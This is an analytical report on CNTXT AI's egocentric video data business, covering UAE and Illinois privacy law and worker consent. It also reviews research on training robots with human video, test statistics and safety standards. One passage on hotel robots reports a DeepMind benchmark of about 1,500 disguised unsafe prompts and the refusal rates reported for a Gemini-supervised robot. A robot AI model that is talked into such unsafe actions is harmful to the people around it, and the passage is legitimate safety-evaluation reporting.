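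The executive regulations could add it, and *Data protection in the UAE*, by the law firm BSA, calls this one of the most anticipated questions about them. But the government had not issued the regulations by 15 June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, by the law firm Al Tamimi, made the same point after the June announcement.

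CNTXT AI has a reasonable reply about contributors. Contributors know they are making training data, and the terms mention customers and commercial use, so a court might treat the sale of their video as part of performing the contract. That argument weakens if the company sells the same video to several labs over many years. The company could also argue that contributors consent when they accept the terms, but the law requires consent to be specific and clear, and a clause saying that anyone who uses the app agrees to everything is poor evidence of that.

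Neither argument covers a contributor's sister whose voice is in the background and who hasn't signed a release. The sister has no contract with the company, which relies on legitimate interests for her data too. The contributor carries much of the risk, because she has promised to get every necessary consent and to cover the company's losses if she doesn't.

The simplest remedy would be a separate consent screen for resale, like the one for voice. The company may have a commercial reason to avoid this, because people can withdraw consent at any time under UAE law, and CNTXT concedes that it may be impossible to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

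#### The safeguards, and a gap in them

The company's written safeguards are quite careful in places. It bans faces from recordings, does not use recordings to identify people, and restricts access to movement data. Clients must sign an agreement covering security and deletion requests before they receive anything. People who appear in a recording by accident can ask the company to remove them, and it promises to contact clients that already have the file. It sets retention periods for most kinds of data, but not for rejected recordings.

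It also classes movement and hand-tracking data as ordinary personal data, on the grounds that nobody uses it to identify anyone. But the UAE law defines biometric data as data that allows identification, including data about behavioural characteristics. The way a person walks or moves their hands can be distinctive, so a long motion capture recording might be biometric data in the UAE, and therefore sensitive, whatever the company intends to do with it.

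#### Whether anyone enforces the law

The UAE's federal law exempts companies in free zones, which are business districts with separate rules, if the zone has its own data protection legislation. Two zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, run active data protection regimes. The *Privacy Policy* of CNTXT FZCO, the company behind KLKT, cites a different zone, the International Free Zone Authority, alongside the federal law. The exemption probably doesn't apply to the company, which itself accepts that the federal law does. Under the KLKT terms, Abu Dhabi Global Market's law governs disputes, but that alone would not place the company under that zone's data regulator.

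In practice, companies have had little reason to fear enforcement of the federal law. Morgan Lewis calls enforcement elusive and says no regulator is clearly in charge of private companies. CNTXT tells contributors to take complaints to the UAE Data Office, but that office never became fully operational. In June, a month before CNTXT's policy took effect, the government announced that a new authority would absorb the office.

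Abu Sheikh counts supportive regulators among the Gulf's advantages, according to EnterpriseAM, and they are an advantage for a supplier. But an American lab that plans to use a dataset for years has to consider the risk that the regulations, if issued, won't include legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing personal data.

#### An American law on biometric data

Buyers are also subject to laws, the best known of which in the US is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face or hand. Before a company collects, buys or otherwise obtains this data, it must tell the person in writing why it wants the data and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data at all. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a successful claim by 1,000 people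 could cost $1 million to $5 million.

KLKT's ban on faces removes the most obvious problem. Hands could still be a problem, because hand-tracking software measures the positions of the finger joints, which a plaintiff could call a scan of hand geometry. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled, in a case against Meta, that the Act doesn't cover measurements that can't identify anyone. The ruling helps CNTXT AI's clients if the finger-joint measurements can't be used to identify workers.

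The Act also applies only to events that take place mainly in Illinois, so it probably doesn't cover a California lab that buys a recording made in Dubai. But the legal risk would grow if CNTXT AI started recording people in American workplaces.

### When the employer asks

KLKT's rules are written for someone who films alone at home and can delete the app. CNTXT AI also records at partner businesses, where its published terms are a poor fit. Contributors must keep everyone else out of the picture, which is close to impossible in a hotel kitchen. The company justifies its treatment of bystanders partly by saying that they appear only in recordings made in homes or other private environments.

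Suppose a hotel in Dubai becomes a partner and a supervisor asks a housekeeper to wear a headband on her shift. The data law requires her consent to be clear, specific and easy to withdraw. This law's definition and conditions of consent don't require it to be freely given, but the European Union's data protection law does. European regulators are generally sceptical of consent that employers obtain from staff, who may fear the consequences of refusing.

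The housekeeper has more to fear than most. Nearly all hotel workers in the UAE are foreigners, and many live there on a visa that their employer sponsors. The sponsor has to renew the visa, and normally only the sponsor can cancel it, according to the UAE government's *General provisions for the residence visa*. If she lost her job, she could stay for a grace period of up to six months, depending on her residence category, and look for another employer. But she would have no wage during that time, and a family abroad might depend on it.

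Labour law protects her to some extent. Under the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (33) of 2021 Concerning Regulating Labour Relations* (2021), an employer needs a worker's written agreement to give her a kind of work that is not in her contract. It may not have her work for someone else except as the law permits, or use threats to make her work or provide a service against her will. Being recorded while she cleans is arguably a different kind of work, because she would also be producing something that another company sells, and her contract probably doesn't mention it. The hotel could argue that she is still just cleaning rooms, since her movements would be the same, so a written agreement would be the safe course.

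If she refused and the hotel dismissed her, she would have a weak remedy. An employer needs a legitimate reason to end a contract, and refusing a camera is a doubtful one. But the UAE government's *Terminating employment contracts* defines a dismissal as unlawful when it is a response to a worker's serious complaint to the labour ministry, or lawsuit, that proves valid, so a worker who had only said no might not qualify. If she did, the court could award at most three months' wages, on top of her notice pay and end-of-service payment. On an assumed wage of 1,500 dirhams a month, the maximum award would be 4,500 dirhams, or about $1,225.

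Domestic workers have even less protection, because they are covered by a separate law instead of this labour law. Robotics labs want video of the chores they do, such as cooking, cleaning and folding laundry. A family could ask its maid to wear the phone and then keep the money itself, and the company would have trouble detecting this from video that shows no faces. KLKT's ban on sharing accounts forbids this, and its identity checks might deter some people, but the checks are better at confirming who gets paid than whose hands are in the video.

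The Illinois law isn't a good model here either, because it lets an employer make the release a condition of employment. It would help the housekeeper more if someone other than her supervisor asked her, if she received extra pay for wearing the headband, and if the hotel had no access to the footage or the names of those who refused. CNTXT AI says it records people with their consent, but it has not published the terms it offers partner businesses or said whether their staff receive any of the money. A buyer could reasonably ask about both before relying on the claim that the data is lawful.

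### What workers in India have said

This work is further along in India, where workers have described it to reporters. Sriramyachandra considers it a good deal because she is at home slicing mangoes anyway. She asked AFP who else would pay her 250 rupees an hour for housework. Rani, a 21-year-old engineering graduate, folds towels on nearly every part of a bed. She calls the job "tolerable", though she feels as if she is always wearing a camera.

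Factories differ because an employer is present. AFP saw eight people wearing head cameras or smart glasses in a textile factory in Karur, among colleagues who were ironing bags and attaching labels to caps. According to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), thousands of Indian factory workers now wear cameras that record every movement. Many fear surveillance, the loss of their jobs and a lack of legal protection, while their employers see greater efficiency and profits. The fear of surveillance is reasonable even if the footage is only for training robots, because it also shows how long a worker takes to fold a bag.

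Data company executives disagree about how robots will affect jobs. Ravi Shankar, chief executive of Objectways, told AFP that robots are supposed to take over some work so that people can do better things. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another data company, denies that robots will steal jobs and imagines a welder in India managing a robot in Prague.

Ponni, a 55-year-old who makes flower garlands by a roadside in Bengaluru, has also accepted money to wear a phone on her forehead. She expects trouble for the next generation of people in work like hers. Her decision is consistent with that worry, because refusing on her own would not delay the robots, and she would lose the fee.

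## Whether recordings of people make robots more capable

Labs pay people like Ponni because they expect the footage to improve their robots. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support that expectation. In some, adding video of people to a robot's training more than doubled its success rate. In others, the same kind of video made the robot worse, usually because the lab had not dealt with the differences between a human hand and a robot's.

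### How a robot learns by copying

A robot policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Labs usually train one by imitation. They collect many thousands of pairs, each matching an observation (what the cameras saw and where the arms were) with the action the demonstrator took at that moment. Training adjusts the policy to make this number as small as possible:

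training loss = average over all pairs of (predicted action − demonstrated action)²

If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2.0 centimetres towards a towel and the policy predicts 1.5, the squared error for that pair is 0.25.

Training a policy with plain squared error works poorly when there are two good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the policy with the lowest loss reaches down the middle and knocks the cup over. Many recent systems therefore use flow matching, in which the policy learns to turn random noise, step by step, into one plausible movement. Training still reduces a squared error, but the trained policy can go left or right instead of averaging the two.

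A robot policy with a low loss can still perform poorly, because the loss is measured only on situations that demonstrators got into. Once the gripper is slightly off course, the camera image differs slightly from anything in the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be worse and the error grows. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, it will on average spend about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of steps spent off course.

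Skilled people rarely make mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of people recovering from one. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes earlier work as using human data mainly for tasks that go to plan, and adds recordings of people recovering from failures. A recording in which a contributor drops a towel, picks it up and finishes folding it may be more useful than a recording of a perfect fold.

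### What a video of a hand leaves out

Egocentric video contains no robot commands or force measurements. If a video shows a person's fingers pinching a towel, the lab has to work out what a robot with two metal fingers should do instead.

The American robotics company Physical Intelligence did not try to work out from video when a gripper should open and close, because it is hard to judge how open a hand is while it holds something. Its policy learned this from robot data alone, according to *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). *Ego2Contact* (2026) partly addresses this gap by predicting touch from egocentric video, but it estimates the touch rather than measuring it.

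#### Finding the hand

Labs make up for the missing commands by estimating where the wrist and finger joints are in each frame. Their software also has to subtract head movement, since turning left makes a still hand appear to move right.

Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, measured how much accuracy matters. They used 532 cooking videos, each filmed simultaneously by a head-mounted camera and four or five fixed cameras, and calculated accurate hand positions from all the views. A leading program using only the head camera's view placed the hand joints an average of 186 millimetres from their true positions. When the researchers moved, turned and resized the estimated hand to fit the real one, the error fell to 16 millimetres. The program's estimate of the hand's shape was about right, but its estimate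 of the hand's position was badly wrong, mostly because of errors in distance.

Robots trained with the accurate hand positions succeeded in 41.5% of trials, compared with 24.7% for those trained with the head-camera estimates and 12.0% for those trained with no human data. This is a good reason to pay more for recordings from a device such as CNTXT AI's KPTUR than for phone video, provided the device locates hands more accurately. CNTXT AI has not said how accurate KPTUR is.

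#### Mapping it to a robot

The lab then converts the hand's movement into one the robot can make. For robots with simple grippers, Kareer and colleagues treated the palm, middle finger and ring finger as a single unit and copied its path.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA (*EgoScale*, 2026) needed data on finger movement as well as wrist movement. When they pretrained a policy on wrist movement alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. Their software takes 21 points on the human hand and searches for the settings of a robot hand's 22 joints that best match them, without bending any joint past its limit.

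#### Training on both kinds of data

Finally, the lab trains one policy on human and robot data together:

total loss = loss on robot data + loss on human data

Labs often draw equal numbers of examples from human video and robot data. If a lab had ten hours of human video for every hour of robot data and simply pooled them, 91% of the examples would be human and the robot data would have little influence on training.

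Some human movements have no robot equivalent. A person tends to pick up a cup from the side, while a gripper may have to take it from the front. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that plain imitation led robots to attempt these human movements, which they could not carry out.

### What happened on real robots

| Study | Robot | Human video | Trials | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
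| Kareer and colleagues | ARX arms, fixed and mobile | 14 hours over four tasks | 20 to 40 per experiment | 32% on tidying a spice rack, without human video | 71% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Galaxea R1 Pro with 22-joint hands | Up to about 20,000 hours | At least 10 per task for each of two training runs | Average task completion of 0.30 with 1,000 hours | 0.71 with 20,000 hours |
| Li, Prakash and colleagues | One arm | 28 hours | 3,480 in total | 12.0% without human video | 41.7% |
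| Li, Yin and colleagues | Two ARX arms | Up to ten times the amount of robot data | 1,800 in total | Robot data only | Worse on two of three tasks with plain imitation |

Kareer and colleagues started from π0.5, a policy that Physical Intelligence had already trained on many tasks, places and types of robot. For each new task they added three to five hours of human video showing something missing from the robot data, such as an unfamiliar kitchen. In one task, the robot could already put eggs in cartons, but only the human video showed people sorting them by colour. Its sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%.

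Success at tidying a dresser rose from 25% to 50%, but that could be luck. If the team ran 20 trials of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would be roughly −4 to +54 percentage points. The improvement on the spice rack is large enough to rule out luck even with 20 trials of each version.

The benefit of human video depended on earlier robot training. Policies gained nothing from the video if they had no robot pretraining, or if their pretraining covered only a quarter of the full variety of robot data. A young lab with little robot data might therefore pay for recordings that don't yet improve its robots.

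The results from Li, Prakash and colleagues are more encouraging for such a lab. Their policy had no robot pretraining, and human video helped most when they had few robot demonstrations of the task. But they had accurate hand positions and gave the policy separate components for human and robot actions. Three designs that were more standard reached 14.7% to 17.5% on the same tasks, slightly above the 12.0% baseline. Labs that buy good recordings and train on them in the usual way may see little improvement.

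NVIDIA's experiment used the recordings most like those CNTXT AI hopes to supply. Much of the video came from shops, repair businesses and food businesses, and only 9.5% from homes. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a robot policy on this video, then added 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot data in which people and robots did similar tasks in matching scenes. The full process raised the average success rate by 54% over a policy with no pretraining. The robot folded a shirt with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, while versions that skipped either stage failed.

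#### When human video made robots worse

Li, Yin and colleagues report the clearest negative result. With plain imitation, robots trained on both human video and robot data did worse than those trained on robot data alone at placing a cup on a saucer and at folding clothes. The human video helped only with bagging groceries, where people and robots pick things up in much the same way.

They then tested that explanation. Performance on the grocery task also fell below the baseline when people packed the items in an odd way that a robot couldn't copy. Human video began to help with the cup task when people handled the cup as the robot would.

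The team also found a way to use the mismatched video by training the policy to predict how the scene would change as well as what to do next. A cup moves onto a saucer in the same way whether a hand or a gripper carries it, so what the policy learns about scene changes transfers even when the hand movements don't. The version that worked best in familiar settings improved performance there by 20% to 30%.

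Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026), in *EgoVerse*, ran a similar experiment on three robots in several labs. Human video improved performance by up to 30%, but one robot got worse at bagging groceries, possibly because its build forced its operators to do the task differently from the people in the videos. Eight hours of varied human video helped little by itself, but it became useful when the researchers added two hours of video of people doing the same task in the robot's own setting.

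These few hours of matched footage could be the most valuable thing CNTXT AI sells. A client can get general footage from many suppliers, but a company with the client's robot on site can film people doing that robot's tasks from the robot's point of view. Scale AI has also seen the opportunity and contributed to EgoVerse.

### "Diversity collapse" and the patent application

CNTXT AI uses "diversity collapse" to mean what researchers usually call poor generalisation. For instance, a robot may learn to fold a white towel on a grey table, then fail when the towel is striped or someone moves the lamp. Researchers more often use "diversity collapse" to describe generative models whose outputs have become too alike.

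The problem is real, but outsiders can't assess the company's solution because its US patent application does not appear to be public. This is normal, as the patent office generally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether CNTXT AI has invented a way to choose what to film, alter footage afterwards or train robots. The company could show the application to a client in confidence, but a successful test in rooms new to the robot would be more persuasive.

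#### New places or more repetition?

The best evidence on how to prevent the problem comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), whose researchers varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. They found that performance in new places roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β × (number of training places)^α, where α is negative and 1 is a perfect score

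In *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), a robot trained to pour water in one place scored 0.14 in new places, while one trained in 16 places scored 0.74. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.86 to 0.26, so each doubling of the number of training places removed, on average, about a quarter of the remaining shortfall.

Adding demonstrations with the same places and objects helped much less than adding new places and objects. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each combination of place and object, and it did not follow a clear power law as the number of demonstrations grew. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, were enough for about 90% success with new objects in new places.

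Demonstrators in that study used hand-held grippers, which record movements more directly than a head camera. There is less evidence for egocentric video, but it supports the same conclusion. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoDex*, recorded 829 hours of tabletop tasks with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint during filming. Li, Prakash and colleagues trained robots on 145 hours of this data and reached 19.4% success, less than half the rate they got from 28 hours of cooking footage in more varied scenes. Punamiya and colleagues also found that new scenes eventually helped more than extra footage of old ones, but they measured how well a model predicted human movements, not robot performance.

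Amirian and colleagues describe a contrary result from an experiment with the number of clips fixed at 200,000. Increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone brought no consistent gain. They work for Hub Labs, which collects varied footage of this kind, so they had no commercial reason to include this result.

The benefit of recording more people is less clear than the benefit of recording in more places. In one study, a policy trained on 300 robot demonstrations by six operators of mixed skill performed worse than one trained on 200 by a single experienced operator. CNTXT AI's 100,000 contributors may be valuable mainly because they provide many different kitchens to record in.

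If so, an hour recorded in a new contributor's home is probably worth more than another hour from the planned round-the-clock site in Amman. To avoid selling repetitive recordings, that site would need to keep changing its rooms and objects, or film tasks matched to a client's robot.

### Could simulation supply the data instead?

One argument for buying recordings is that simulation alone can't replace them. In a simulator, a robot can practise a task millions of times without breaking anything, and the software records every command and force exactly. This works well for walking, where the main problem is the robot's own balance, but less well for handling towels, food and loose packaging, whose bending and friction are hard to calculate. Someone also has to build every simulated kitchen, and a robot trained in clean simulated rooms can fail in cluttered real ones.

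NVIDIA sells simulation software and would benefit if simulation were enough. Yet according to Amirian and colleagues, it trained its GR00T N1 robot model on synthetic data, real robot data and human video. That supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because none of the experiments above compares 1,000 hours of recordings with simulation that cost the same.

#### Learned world models

A learned world model is a newer kind of simulator. Developers train it on video to predict what will happen next, so they don't have to program the physics of objects such as towels. This could reduce the need for real robots, but it still requires recordings. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video. Its developers are potential customers for a company like CNTXT AI.

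Training a world model on more video doesn't always make it better at planning a robot's movements. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), extra training data improved predictions on natural video but had no significant effect on planning. The researchers suggest that the robot tasks may have been too simple to show a benefit.

The American company Dyna Robotics (2026) has gone furthest with human video. In August it announced DYNA-2, a policy built on a world model and trained on more than a million hours of it. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna tested the model on 39 tasks before giving it any robot data, and every score improved as the amount of video grew. It then added robot training and measured the average score on 14 tasks:

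| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

One task improved suddenly, which the average doesn't show. With 100,000 hours of recordings or less, the robot never turned a key in a lockbox, but with a million hours it succeeded 90% of the time.

#### Teleoperation

Teleoperation is a more serious alternative, but it is slow and expensive. The DROID project needed 50 people and 12 months to collect 350 hours of robot data in 564 scenes. In the EgoMimic study, people could record 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands, compared with 135 through a robot. Training on two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data also scored higher than training on three hours of robot data, 128 points to 74.

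Kareer and colleagues found human video nearly as good as data from the target robot on two of three tasks, but clearly worse on the third, clearing a table. Data from a different model of robot also helped less on that task, so some of the human video's shortfall came from the difference between bodies rather than from anything specific to humans.

Researchers disagree about whether a lab can do without robot data. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports that replacing a quarter of the 30 minutes of teleoperation data with egocentric video raised success from 65% to 72.5%, and that using only human video worked best. The DexWild study, which Amirian and colleagues also review, found that performance fell when the share of human data was too high. HumanEgo used a method designed to make human and robot data look alike to the policy, which may explain the difference. For now a lab would be unwise to give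 up teleoperation entirely, since NVIDIA needed four hours of matched robot data to get its best results, even with 20,000 hours of human video.

### What a buyer could measure

A lab that is offered another 1,000 hours of recordings could train one policy with them and one without, keeping everything else the same, and compare the two on its own robot. It should test them in rooms and with objects that appear in neither training set, and run the trials in random order. The person scoring the trials shouldn't know which policy is in use.

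The number of trials it needs depends on the size of the improvement it wants to detect. For success rates near 50%, a rough rule is:

trials per policy = 4 / (difference in success rate)²

To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a lab needs about 100 trials per policy for a 20-point gain, about 400 for a 10-point gain and about 1,600 for a 5-point gain. With 20 trials per policy, as in several of these studies, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 45 points or more.

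#### The value of the next 1,000 hours

Zheng and colleagues measured how the error in predicting human movements fell as they added data:

loss = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The stated unit of D is hours, but the loss would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error, so D is almost certainly in thousands of hours. The unit doesn't affect the value of extra data, which depends only on the ratio of the new total to the old one.

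The table applies the formula to the lab's purchase of 1,000 hours at $20 an hour, the invented price from the discussion of contributors' pay. It assumes that task completion rose steadily with the logarithm of hours, from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000.

| Hours the lab already has | Fall in loss | Gain in task completion | Price per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0021 | 9.5 points | $2,100 |
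| 5,000 | 0.0005 | 2.5 points | $8,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 0.7 points | $30,000 |

The same recordings are worth about 14 times as much to the first lab as to the last. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns in the sense that each doubling of the data helped by a similar amount, but each extra hour helped less than the one before. Dyna's results follow the same pattern. Going from 100,000 hours to a million added 8 points, an average of more than 110,000 extra hours per point.

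This is awkward for a supplier whose best customers are large labs, because the labs with the most money may already have the most data. CNTXT AI would do better to sell them recordings of tasks and places missing from their data, where they are still near the top of the table.

A lab in the bottom row couldn't confirm a gain of 0.7 points with robot trials, because it would need about 80,000 per policy. It could instead check how well each policy predicts the movements in human recordings that neither was trained on. In NVIDIA's experiment, this measure closely tracked robot performance. But the world-model study shows that better predictions don't always lead to better robots, so the lab should still run robot trials on the tasks it cares about most.

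#### Comparing the price with the alternatives

Another way to price the video is by how much teleoperation it replaces. In the experiment by Li, Prakash and colleagues, robots trained with human video and demonstrations from five places succeeded 53.6% of the time, the same rate as robots trained without human video on demonstrations from ten places. The 28 hours of video replaced 250 robot demonstrations for each of six tasks, or 1,500 in all.

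At EgoMimic's pace of 135 demonstrations an hour, collecting 1,500 by teleoperation would take about 11 hours, plus the work of setting up five more places for each task. So an hour of video replaced less than half an hour of teleoperation, although the lab could reuse the video for other tasks. That pace comes from a different robot and different tasks, so a buyer would need to repeat the calculation with its own costs.

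Comparing CNTXT AI's recordings with free video is an even tougher test. Hub Labs has released 10,124 hours of video of people at work, which companies may use commercially if they give credit. Egocentric-100K, also public, has 100,405 hours of manual labour under a similarly permissive licence, though at low resolution. A buyer should therefore train a third policy on 1,000 hours of free video. If CNTXT AI's recordings do no better, they are worth paying for only if the buyer needs their legal terms.

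Before any of this, the buyer can check how varied the recordings really are, using only a list of places and hours. Amirian and colleagues calculate an "effective number":

effective number of places = e^(−sum of p × ln p), where p is each place's share of the hours

If 100 kitchens each supply 1% of the hours, the effective number of kitchens is 100. If one supplies half and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is about 20. By this measure, Hub Labs' 15,548 places have an effective number of 7,244. The buyer should also ask for each camera's lens details, because human video brought no benefit when Li, Prakash and colleagues badly mismatched the apparent size of objects in human and robot pictures.

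CNTXT AI does not appear to have published the number of places in its recordings, or results from any robot trained on them.

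## How a robot is tested and put to work, in Milpitas and the Gulf

CNTXT AI tests clients' robots and partners' hardware at its deployment centre in Milpitas. These tests could produce the robot results that its data business has yet to publish. Abu Sheikh told EnterpriseAM that, after testing, he wants to put the clients' robots to work at the Gulf sites where the company gathered their training data. For example, a robotics lab might buy recordings from a Dubai hotel's laundry, train its robot on them, test the robot in Milpitas and send it to work in that laundry.

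The experiments with matched footage give this idea some support, but the lab could not tell from a good result in that laundry how its robot would do in the next hotel.

### What is known about the office

So far this is a plan, and CNTXT AI has not named a robot it has tested, a hardware partner or a workplace where a client's robot is now running. Al Bayan reports that the 500 partner businesses include factories and hotels that offer places to test robots, which is useful access but not a deployment. Confidentiality could explain why the robots' makers are unnamed, but it explains the unnamed workplaces less well, because a hotel with a working robot would normally want to publicize it.

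The hiring plan suggests that the office is mainly for sales, since it lists two vice presidents and a commercial team of 15 to 25 but does not mention engineers or technicians. During testing, someone has to reset the scene after each trial, repair broken grippers and work out why the robot failed. The company may already have these people, send them from Abu Dhabi or rely on its clients' engineers.

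Agility, an American maker of humanoid robots, opened a much larger site in neighbouring Fremont in July. It covers 60,000 square feet, twice the area CNTXT AI plans for Dubai and Abu Dhabi together, and Agility will hire nearly 200 people, according to SVDaily's *Robotics Company Agility Opens 60,000 Square-Foot Facility* (2026). The comparison shows the scale of serious development work, though a company that only tests other people's robots needs less room.

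CNTXT AI benefits from being near its American customers as well as in their time zone. Being nearby probably matters more for robots than for annotation, because a supplier can send labelled text over the internet, but a robot's engineers usually need to be in the room when it fails.

The US has banned imports of Chinese humanoids over data security fears, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder*. Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, account for around 75% of the world's humanoid shipments. CNTXT AI would probably have to test new Chinese models in the Gulf.

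The office is also meant to sell to American customers and bring US companies into Gulf AI projects, but CNTXT AI has not named any project that an American company has joined through it.

Other Emirati companies are expanding in the US. Besides enlarging its Buffalo site, Core42 has leased space in a Minneapolis office tower that is due to become an AI data centre. Core42's parent, G42, set up a Delaware company in 2025, and G42-backed Presight sells in the US through partners.

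### From the test bench to a hotel laundry

CNTXT AI has not published its test procedure, but a careful team would take roughly the following steps before leaving a robot to fold towels in a hotel laundry.

The team starts by defining the task. "Fold towels" is too vague, because they have to decide which towels, how fast, how neatly, and whether the robot still succeeds if it drops one and picks it up again. These choices can change the score a lot. In a simulated test in November, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts but scored 71 out of 100 when unfinished attempts earned partial credit.

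The team then runs repeated trials on a test bench, with the same robot and software and a fixed time limit. It should vary the towels, lighting and starting positions, and decide in advance how many trials to run. If it stops after a lucky streak, the measured success rate will be too high.

#### What 96 successes in 100 trials mean

If a robot succeeds in 96 of 100 trials, its true success rate could still be noticeably higher or lower than 96%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for success rates, gives the plausible range:

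interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.96), n is the number of trials (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 90.2% to 98.4%. The robot fails about once in ten attempts at the lower end and once in 60 at the upper end.

Many jobs also consist of several steps that all have to go right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is:

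chance of finishing = (success rate per step)^(number of steps)

A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time finishes a ten-step job about 66% of the time. With only 100 trials, the true figure could be from about 35% to 85%. To finish the whole job 96% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.6% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent. Poor lighting can spoil all of them at once, so failures tend to occur in the same attempts, leaving more attempts without any failures than the formula predicts. A robot that detects a failed step can also try it again. With one retry at each step and the same 96% chance of success, it finishes about 98% of the time instead of 66%.

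#### Safety

Counting injuries in trials is a poor way to show that a robot is safe. If nobody is injured in n trials, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred trials without an injury are compatible with a rate of one injury every 33 trials. The team would need about 30,000 injury-free trials to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Safety standards deal with this by requiring engineers to look for hazards in the design. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Engineers list the ways a robot could injure someone and judge how likely and how serious each injury would be. They then reduce the risk by changing the design if they can, adding guards or sensors if they can't, and using warnings for whatever risk is left. Where people and robots share a space, the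 standard also limits how hard the robot may press or strike each part of the body. Another standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that assist people outside factories and may suit a hotel better.

Neither was written with two-legged robots in mind. The usual safe response to a fault is to cut power to the motors, but a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. A separate standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a draft in 2025. A wheeled base avoids most of this problem and suits the laundry's flat floor.

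Hotel robots also need to refuse when guests try to talk them into something dangerous. Google DeepMind has released about 1,500 prompts that test whether a robot's AI refuses disguised unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a robot supervised by Google's model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives 98.8%. The two outlets may be reporting different measures. The lower figure would mean that about 18 of the 1,500 prompts worked.

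#### Adapting to the site

Robots often fail at a new site for reasons nobody thought to test. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes several cases. Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on nearly every surface but failed on one very rough carpet, and the team then bought a bunch of carpets. Fetch Robotics assumed in simulation that warehouse workers would always go to the nearest robot, and its software performed much worse because they didn't.

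CNTXT AI's plan should help here, because the company already has footage of the site. But video from a head-worn camera shows the towels and tables better than it shows how a robot's wheels behave on a wet floor. The team would still have to map the building, collect some robot data there and repeat the trials.

The American company Robot.com says in *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026) that it can go from a first site visit to autonomous work in as little as eight to twelve weeks. It is offering the robot, which has arms and a wheeled base, to hotels, restaurants and warehouses. The timeline is a vendor's best case, but CNTXT AI's clients can use it for comparison.

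#### The supervised pilot

In a pilot, the robot does real work while someone stands by with a stop button. The staff should record every time a person helps, even if they only straighten a towel before the robot reaches for it. If a robot finishes 96% of its tasks but a person helps with every third towel, it is not doing the job by itself.

A robot can be used commercially even if it occasionally needs help. According to Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, calls a person when it can't handle an item. The important factors are how often this happens and how long each call takes.

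The last step is to work out the cost per task, which software can change as much as hardware can. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled real robot arms and tried to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average AI processing cost of $164.34 each. New controls let it send several commands at once without waiting for another AI response, and it succeeded in all ten, at $12.72 each. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Even the improved version would be far too expensive for a laundry.

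### Are very few humanoid robots at work?

Abu Sheikh told EnterpriseAM that very few humanoid robots are deployed anywhere yet. Three research firms have counted the humanoids that manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. The Hindustan Times reports Smart Analytics Global's count, WAM's *GITEX World RobotiX 2026 brings humanoid debuts, next-gen embodied AI to Dubai* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's, and UA.News' *Dubai opens UAE’s first humanoid robot showroom* reports International Data Corporation's (IDC's).

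| Research firm | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Growth in a year | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% | Nearly 60,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | 300% | More than 50,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% | Not given |

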